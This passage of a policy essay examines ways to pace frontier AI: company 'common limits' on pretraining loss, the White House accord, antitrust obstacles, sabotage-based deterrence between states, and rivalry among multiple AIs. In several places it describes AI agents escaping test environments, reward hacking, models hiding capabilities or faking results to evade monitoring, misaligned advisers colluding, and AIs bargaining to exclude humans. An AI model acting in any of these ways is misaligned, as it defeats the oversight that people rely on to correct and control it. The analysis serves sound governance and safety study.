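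Since then, governments have continued to focus on testing. On 9 November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. The framework could help a later treaty, because countries that measure danger the same way will find it easier to agree on when to stop training.

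Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks as elements of the compact. Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The G20 is a sensible forum because both the United States and China belong to it, but Trump's position in September suggests that American support will be hard to get.

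Governments that do not want a halt could still keep the option open at fairly low cost. Barnett recommends that they locate AI chips, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. He also wants them to keep chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. Governments would learn more about models and accidents from the three elements named for the Manchester Compact, but they would not learn where the chips are.

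## Limits agreed between AI companies

AI companies could slow down without waiting for a treaty. They know more than any government about what their next models can do, and they are few enough that their leaders sat around one table at the White House in September 2026. But each company stands to lose money and influence if it slows down and a rival does not.

### Why a company that fears the outcome still races

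In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI employees told managers that the company was not adequately monitoring its new models during tests. The managers answered that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to a New York Times report cited in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026).

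A simple game shows how sensible people can end up in this situation. Companies A and B each choose to pause or race. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, *t* |
| **A races** | *t*, 0 | 1, 1 |

The type of game depends on *t*, the payoff from racing while the other company pauses. If *t* is 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both paused. If *t* is 2, it is an assurance game. Each company prefers to pause if the other pauses, and races only because it fears that the other will.

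The value of *t* depends partly on how dangerous a company thinks racing is. Suppose winning safely is worth 5, a disaster is worth 0, and *r* is the chance that racing alone ends in disaster. Then *t* = 5(1 − *r*). A company that puts *r* at 20% gets *t* = 4 and faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 60% gets *t* = 2 and would rather pause. With the other payoffs fixed, the change happens at 40%. Two companies that disagree about the risk may therefore disagree about whether they face a prisoner's dilemma.

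Fear of disaster is still not enough to make a company pause. If *t* is 2 and A gives B a chance *p* of pausing, A expects 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so pausing is better only if *p* is above 1/2. With more companies, that level of trust is harder to reach. If a pause needs six others to comply and each has an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 85% each, it is about 38%, which is below 1/2, so even a company that wants to stop would race.

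### How a narrow lead reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up, rather than whether to pause or race. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and *s* is the probability that its AI is safe. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e* measures enmity, so a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

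Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower holds back only if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), *s* is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50%, and if it falls to 0.2, the leader chooses full safety. Adding teams tends to make disaster more likely, because it usually narrows the gap between the best two.

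In the model, more information can increase the danger. One example has two complete enemies whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses *s* = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each knows both capabilities, the chance averages about 67%, because close rivals can see that they are close.

This seems to count against companies telling one another how advanced their AI is. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and in an assurance game companies need information about one another to trust that a pause is holding. Publishing capabilities might speed up a race if there is no agreed limit, but could help support a limit once companies have agreed on one. The model also assumes that one winner takes everything and that safety always slows development, and either assumption may be false for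 real companies.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures it had long kept private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thinks shared safety measures are more urgent. He proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and stay within them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone.

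Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next, its loss over *N* tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.69 means about 50%.

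The table combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, where higher is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) list the numbers.

| Model or stage | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
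| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | |

The range in the last row is a forecast, and Pachocki does not propose it as the limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects those monitors to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to get better at noticing that they are in a test.

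Companies may have little time to negotiate. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Going from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 would take about three years at the old rate, but five or six months at the new one. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), Pachocki also thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, which might make AI progress faster than monitoring improves.

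The acceleration could be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has this worry and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. It also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki says he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Companies would therefore have to set the limit well above the loss at which they expect trouble, giving up some abilities that would have been harmless.

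Loss has a practical advantage over most tests. It falls gradually during pretraining, so a company can watch it and stop the run at the limit. A test of finished models shows that a model is too capable only after somebody has built it.

### What a limit on loss would miss

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own losses, but gives three reasons why a limit on loss alone would not work.

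One problem with limiting loss is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's own index and o1 scores 142.5. A limit can therefore block a lower-scoring model and allow a higher-scoring one. Barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scores 137, and allowed o3, which scores 149. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

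*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that regulation faces a similar problem, because rules tied to the scale of pretraining weaken when progress comes from elsewhere. It also cited growing evidence that gains from pretraining were ending, but OpenAI's figures for 2026 contradict this. Both stages of training now contribute to progress, so a limit on one would slow it without stopping it.

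The best estimate of how much a limit on loss would slow AI progress comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, finds that models with the same loss still improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that applied to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve their speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to them, since companies under a limit would put more effort into methods the limit still allowed.

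Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises his argument that a company can change how it trains a model in ways that raise the model's loss without making it less capable. For example, a company could make its model slightly worse at predicting the kind of text in the test but leave its useful skills intact.

Kaplan's third objection, the most serious for loss of control, is that companies that can no longer improve pretraining will do more reinforcement learning. This may be more dangerous because it rewards results and can therefore reward cheating. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI found the same problem in the training behind the July break-in. A limit on loss could therefore result in fewer highly capable models but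 a larger share of misaligned ones.

Kaplan proposes measuring three more things: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

### The same text in different tokens

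Even if companies comply honestly, a limit on prediction loss needs a common unit. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict, which lowers the average loss per token.

Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, and the terms −ln *pᵢ* add up to 120 for each. One model divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, so their losses per token are 120/130, or 0.92, and 120/170, or 0.71. A lower limit of 0.75 per token would stop the second model and leave the first well within the limit, although they predict equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models the same score, which is 0.20 if the passage has 600 characters.

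OpenAI employees quickly replied that the essay was not a specific proposal and that such adjustments are easy. The arithmetic is easy, but Manheim objects that people who want a common rule in good faith should not leave their rivals to explain why it needs adjusting.

Choosing the text is a harder problem. Each company tests its models on its own private code, and Kaplan warns that outsiders can therefore compare only the trends, not the numbers. The companies could use one shared text, but a company that had seen it could train on it or deliberately avoid training on anything similar. An independent evaluator would have to keep the text secret and run the models itself, so the companies would have to give the evaluator access to their most valuable unreleased work.

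### Limiting research instead of models

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks companies should not pace AI by restricting models. Under a limit on how low a model's loss may go, researchers would keep finding better methods and could use them all at once when the limit ended. If spies stole those methods, the limit might end sooner than planned. He would rather limit computing power or delay the release of finished models.

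Westover and Sheffield (2026) develop the first of these ideas in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* A company would agree to limit the computing power it uses to make AI more capable, and could use the rest for safety research and serving customers. It is hard to decide what counts as capability research, because companies have an incentive to describe their work as safety research. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let some capability research go uncounted, and they ignore activities that need little computing power.

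A limit on computing power would cover reinforcement learning, because trial-and-error training uses computing power like any other training. It would not stop a good idea that needs only a small experiment. Companies would also have to let somebody see how they use their chips, which would reveal more about their plans than a single number for each model. Limits on computing and on loss could be combined, since a company that avoided one might still be constrained by the other.

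### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI has already paused work unilaterally. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The two accounts may describe one long pause or two short ones.

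The pause shows that a leading developer can stop without a law or a treaty, at least briefly and after a public scandal. But it did not last, and by 22 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and had an even better model internally. Its rivals also kept working. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's published curve includes three unreleased models dated August, September and November, the last clearly more capable than anything Anthropic has released.

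OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again. A company can honestly believe it has fixed a problem and be wrong, particularly when every extra week is expensive. Pachocki's proposal would improve on this because companies would agree on the condition for restarting before they stopped. Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. That is a good principle for a company facing an obvious danger, but it doesn't remove the need for common limits.

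### The White House pledge of 29 September

The widest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, and with Brockman for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and afterwards.
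- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor checks it again.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Altman has suggested that they discuss perplexity at those meetings, so they could negotiate a common limit there. The accord currently contains no such limit, and none of its four layers requires a company to stop training.

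The accord also has no outside enforcement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Görgen notes that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose penalties. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring has failed, the company's board hears about it, but nobody has to tell its rivals. The accord therefore does little for a company that would stop if it could be sure others had. Sharing the auditors' findings among the signatories would help more than adding a fifth layer.

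Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a more permanent body since July, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by early 2027. Among other things, it would define how companies report incidents. Görgen objects that the companies whose agents escaped control would be writing the rules, and OpenAI's slow disclosures support his objection. But the companies also have the technical knowledge, so the body could still be useful if outsiders had votes on it and could publish what they found.

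### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint cap on AI models could look like one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, claiming that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). A signed limit would be much stronger evidence of a deal than similar public statements are.

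A good motive might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies could argue that their case is different because they were setting a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently than a plain limit on output.

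Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let large companies use safety as an excuse to keep out smaller ones. But guidance would not stop customers from suing, because it only tells companies what regulators intend to do. The companies would probably need a law if they wanted to limit training rather than just talk about testing.

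Companies could avoid much of the legal problem by acting separately. Each may decide on its own to stop training at a certain loss, and may publish that decision. But a company in an assurance game wants to promise to stop only if the others do, and a series of such promises starts to look like an agreement. An unconditional promise is legally safest, but it is also the kind companies are least willing to make.

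### If somebody crosses the limit anyway

Before the threshold, a limit agreed between companies could help even if it only halved the speed of progress, as long as researchers used the extra months to build the monitoring that Pachocki wants. A few companies can also agree much faster than governments can negotiate a treaty. Their agreement would be most useful as an early version of a binding one, because it would test the measurements and inspections before governments had to rely on them.

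The agreement would be weaker if a company outside it continued past the limit. None of the accord's signatories is Chinese, and Scher and colleagues expected an American pause to last only about six months. The signatories could reserve the right to leave if an outsider passed the limit. This would make joining less risky, but it would also allow one outsider to restart the race for everybody.

If the outsider's system had already crossed the threshold, the agreement would restrain neither that system nor its developer. The signatories could still warn one another, share defences and refuse to sell chips or cloud computing to the developer. But their own models would be less capable than the outsider's, partly because they had kept to the agreed limits. This is a reason to include as many developers as possible, and also a reason not to rely on a private agreement once an outsider is close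 to the threshold.

A misaligned model at a signatory company could also interfere with the measurements. A model has little opportunity to fake its own pretraining loss, which is measured by comparing its predictions with a fixed text before it has learned to act as an agent. Kaplan's additional measures cover more of the danger but are easier to fake. For example, a model could appear safer than it is by hiding its ability to evade monitoring. AI agents also increasingly write the code and run the tests, so an older model could alter a newer one's results, including its loss.

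The decision to restart is more vulnerable to deception by the model than the decision to stop. Companies can stop when a measurement reaches an agreed limit, without trusting the model. To restart, they have to show that they can understand and monitor it, and much of their evidence would come from how models behave in tests. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that restarting is safe, even if it is. Companies that took this seriously might have to stay below the limit for years. A company that wanted to move on could accept weaker evidence, which a model that planned well enough could provide by behaving well in tests.

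## Deterrence between states through threats of sabotage

A government that sees a foreign developer ignore every agreed limit can still try to sabotage the project. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using this threat as a deterrent. They called the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that comes close to dominating others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its project, which gives it a reason not to seek dominance.

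Rival states have two reasons to sabotage an AI project. Its owner may dominate them if it succeeds, and they are also in danger if the owner loses control of the system. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who reply to critics of this form of deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop better AI without human help.

MAIM is partly a forecast of what states will do and partly a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, splits the forecast into three steps, assuming that the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would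 back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three steps happen. His numbers for the first two steps imply a 42% chance of a delay, whether or not the United States backs down.

### From spying to attacks on data centres

The possible responses, from mildest to most severe, are spying, covert sabotage (such as degrading a training run), open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and their power supplies, and wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder ones gives the other government time to back down and makes clear what the attacker objects to.

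Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to avoid fortifying them in ways that alarm rivals. Delaney adds that people who favour the scheme could choose not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. This could be dangerous because weak security lets in thieves as well as foreign saboteurs, and it might also let out agents like those in the July break-in.

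### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can deter a state only if its rivals can see its progress, sabotage its project, and make it believe their threats, and if both sides agree on what would trigger sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) find problems with all four conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
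|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see what is happening | States can usually detect a missile attack in time to respond | Large data centres are visible, but the abilities of the models inside are not |
| Rivals can reach the target | Enough weapons survive a first strike to devastate the attacker | Owners can return to a saved copy of the model and rebuild |
| Both sides know where the line is | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI takes over research gradually |
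| Both sides believe the threat | A state under nuclear attack has little reason to hold back | A state must risk war over a project that has not yet hurt anyone |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard for judging MAIM. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage.

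This answers two of the objections but strengthens another. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first. A government with secure nuclear weapons can wait because it can still retaliate later. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long may lose its only chance to act, so it has a reason to strike early.

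States have often failed to strike in time. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A nuclear bomb is also much easier to recognise than a dangerous AI project.

### When a strike looks worthwhile

Suppose state A runs an AI project and state B is deciding whether to attack it. Let *p* be the chance that the project, if left alone, ends in disaster for B, and let *V* be B's loss in that case. An attack costs B an amount *c*, including any retaliation, and removes a fraction *q* of the danger. Waiting has an expected loss of *pV*, and attacking has an expected loss of *c* + (1 − *q*)*pV*. B does better by attacking if

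c + (1 − q)pV < pV, which means p > c/(qV).

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a simpler version in which a conflict always removes the threat, so *q* is 1. In that version, if *V* is 100 and *c* is 20, B attacks when *p* is above 20%. If an attack removes only half the danger, *p* must be above 40%. If the attack might also start a nuclear war, and *c* rises to 60 as a result, *p* would have to be above 120%, which is impossible, so B never attacks.

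Minor sabotage can be worthwhile at a much lower *p*. If it lowers B's payoff by 1 and removes a tenth of the danger, B gains overall when *p* is above 10%. This fits MIRI's account of war games about superintelligence, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, slowing AI development but never halting it.

Suppose success is worth 100 to State A, the project costs 5, and rivals have a 90% chance of wrecking it. A still gains 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 on average, so it goes ahead. Analysts at the research organisation RAND made a similar objection in 2025, arguing that a state loses about as much when its project is sabotaged as when it gives the project up voluntarily. If rivals also imposed a punishment worth 10 whenever they wrecked the project, A's average result would fall to 10 − 5 − 9 = −4. But they would then have to attack something besides the project,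 and MIRI thinks this would make escalation much more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend heavily on defences and might avoid the riskiest methods, and its rivals would learn that it was hostile. This is a fair argument that threats could provide more time, as a limit agreed between companies might.

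### False alarms and missed ones

B has to estimate *p* from incomplete intelligence. Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible errors in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model that needs few chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals.

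If B demands better evidence before attacking, it will attack fewer harmless projects but miss more dangerous ones. Suppose that 10 out of 100 foreign projects would end in disaster if left alone. B's spies raise the alarm about 8 of those 10, and also about 18 of the 90 harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the project is dangerous is 8/26, or about 31%. If B attacks whenever *p* is above 20%, it attacks all 26 projects, and 18 of the attacks are mistakes. With a stricter standard of evidence, B might attack only 5 harmless projects but catch only 5 dangerous ones, missing 5 instead of 2.

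Rivals will also try to mislead each other. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to pretend it is behind, and Arnold expects AI to make this deception more convincing. He also describes a spiral in which each side considers attacking because it thinks the other is about to. The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 give foreign governments some real information, but the companies choose what to publish and when.

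### Hidden sites, fast progress and escalation

Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers could move underground or spread their training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and produce too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them properly would slow a developer down. This is a good answer for now, but it will weaken if the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

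There may already be too many AI-related sites to sabotage. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of them in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz points out that covert sabotage may also get harder, because AI systems will do more of the work and check it for errors. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. Governments would then have no smaller steps for testing each other's resolve.

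How much time states would have to respond is also disputed. MIRI worries that AI systems could improve themselves too quickly for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that the process would take months to years, and say that states could set an earlier threshold for acting if necessary. But research is being automated gradually, and nobody can say what success rate by AI agents on research tasks should prompt China to attack. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some of these tasks in seven months.

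Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat can deter even when the line that would trigger it is vague. The United States has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack. But everyone would know if the grid went down, whereas two governments could look at the same AI laboratory and honestly disagree about whether it had crossed the line.

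Escalation may be the most serious problem. In 2018, the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Wildeford and Delaney think China might not dare to carry out even a limited attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence creates a risk of war with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps and better communication would reduce it. Their reply is convincing if governments are already frightened enough to attack. According to Mazarr, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think this way yet, so threats of sabotage could create a danger that does not exist today.

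Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons for and against expecting a government to risk war to stop a rival's AI development. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

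### How a leading state could show restraint

A leading state could instead try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made it strong enough to do so.

Ordinary promises are weak because an aggressive government will break them if it gains more from dominance than it loses by breaking a promise. Spending money in advance to prove good intentions does not help either, because an aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack and would pay the same amount. A peaceful government might also be voted out, or change its mind once it had overwhelming power.

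Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures. The United States could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide their models. Congress could take more control over first strikes. The government could also keep many AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This might still fail because a country with powerful AI might no longer need the chips or might take them back by force.

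Restraint works better when rivals are unsure how much danger they face. If they would attack when their estimate of *p* is above 20%, lowering it from 25% to 15% is enough to prevent an attack.

But *p* includes both domination and loss of control. Suppose the 25% is a 15% chance of domination plus a 10% chance that the leader loses control of its AI. A perfectly believable promise not to dominate removes the 15%, so the rivals no longer attack, but the 10% remains. Such a promise can therefore prevent a war but also remove outside pressure on a dangerous project. A pause in development would reduce both dangers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two states and suggests that the leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

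Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI at all. He also wants the United States to disperse and protect its data centres and make the rest of society more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry so that conflict becomes less attractive. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs AI projects to remain vulnerable. Mazarr's plan makes sense if, as he expects, AI improves gradually and unevenly and no single advance lets one country dominate. But data centres that can survive a foreign attack may also be harder to shut down if the system running on them is misaligned.

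### Does the threat restrain AI or only people?

Like a fine, MAIM restrains people who have something to lose, and that may be enough until AI plans better than humans. A misaligned system might not share their fears. If it wants to keep running, it may take the threat seriously, but it could respond by hiding its abilities or copying itself elsewhere. MAIM relies on foreign governments to attack such a system, but Rendall and colleagues mention that it could send them copies of itself and promise to help them dominate the world.

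Carrying out the threat can still stop an AI system, whatever its goals, if the attackers destroy every machine it runs on. Sabotage that only interferes with training is less reliable and could leave a model misaligned instead of weak. Delaney notes that China could plant hidden faults in an American model, or just claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for anything sensitive, but a government that thought it was losing a race might use it anyway.

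Once governments rely on AI for strategic advice, an AI system may estimate *p*, *q* and *c* for them. If leaders attack when *p* is above 20%, an adviser can start a war by reporting 25% instead of 15%, and few people could check the figure. Good AI advice could prevent a war by correcting human mistakes, but Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders may rely on it too much in a crisis, when they have little time to question it. Misaligned advisers in two rival capitals could also collude, each reporting that the other country's project was harmless, so that neither government would see a reason to attack.

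Threats of sabotage would be less vulnerable to bad advice if governments tied them to something people can check for themselves. MIRI suggests setting the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Sabotage would then be a way to enforce a fixed limit like the one in the draft treaty. Governments would have to agree on that limit before they came to depend on AI to tell them whether a rival had broken it.

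## Whether rival AIs would protect humans, tested on colonial history

If laws, pledges and threats of sabotage all fail to keep AI below the threshold, the one remaining defence may be a multipolar world, where rival AI systems stop one another from taking over.

### The case for many AIs

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argues in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul* (2023) that the only method that has ever restrained kings and cheats is making powerful people compete under fair rules. Lawyers expose other lawyers' tricks, and companies expose other companies' lies. He wants AI systems to do the same. Each advanced system would have a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware. People and other AIs could refuse to do business with any unregistered system. A system that reported another's misconduct would earn rewards such as extra memory or processing power.

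Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, admits that AIs may find it hard to stay separate enough to compete sincerely. He also accepts that somebody must make and enforce rules, because competitive systems fail without them.

The economist Robin Hanson expects ordinary competition to do much to protect humans from AI. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he points out that other armies limit what an army can do, and that employees can leave a bad employer. He expects AIs to face similar competition from other AIs, and people to have AI advisers. An AI running a whole company might turn against its owners, but human managers sometimes do that already, and Hanson thinks the usual remedies are good enough. His argument assumes that AI improves gradually and that many suppliers offer systems of similar ability.

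In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes dividing large tasks among many AIs. Some AIs suggest plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan, specialised AIs carry it out in small steps, and other AIs audit the results. No single AI has to be trustworthy as long as the AIs do not collude.

### How AIs could make a deal without humans

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligent systems with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He thinks the natural outcome is that the systems cooperate with one another and leave humans out. They could do this by bargaining, verifying one another's promises, or merging.

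Bargaining requires the least common ground between AIs. Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight over resources worth 100, and the fight would destroy 20. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each expects 40. An equal split without a fight gives each 50, so both prefer it even if they have nothing else in common.

Humans could bargain too, but from a weak position. Let *h* be the chance that humans win a war against the AIs and *d* the amount the war destroys. AIs that care only about resources expect (1 − *h*)(100 − *d*) from fighting, so the most they would concede to humans is

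100 − (1 − h)(100 − d).

If *h* is 10% and *d* is 20, that is 28. If *h* is 1% and *d* is 1, it is about 2. Humans can therefore get a reasonable deal even with little chance of winning a war, provided they can make it very damaging.

A deal also needs enforcement, which depends on verification. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves to make inspection easier. Humans could not join such a deal on equal terms because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. An AI that robbed humans might still keep the trust of other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a man taking eggs from his own hen, which does not lead anyone who sees it to conclude that he is a thief.

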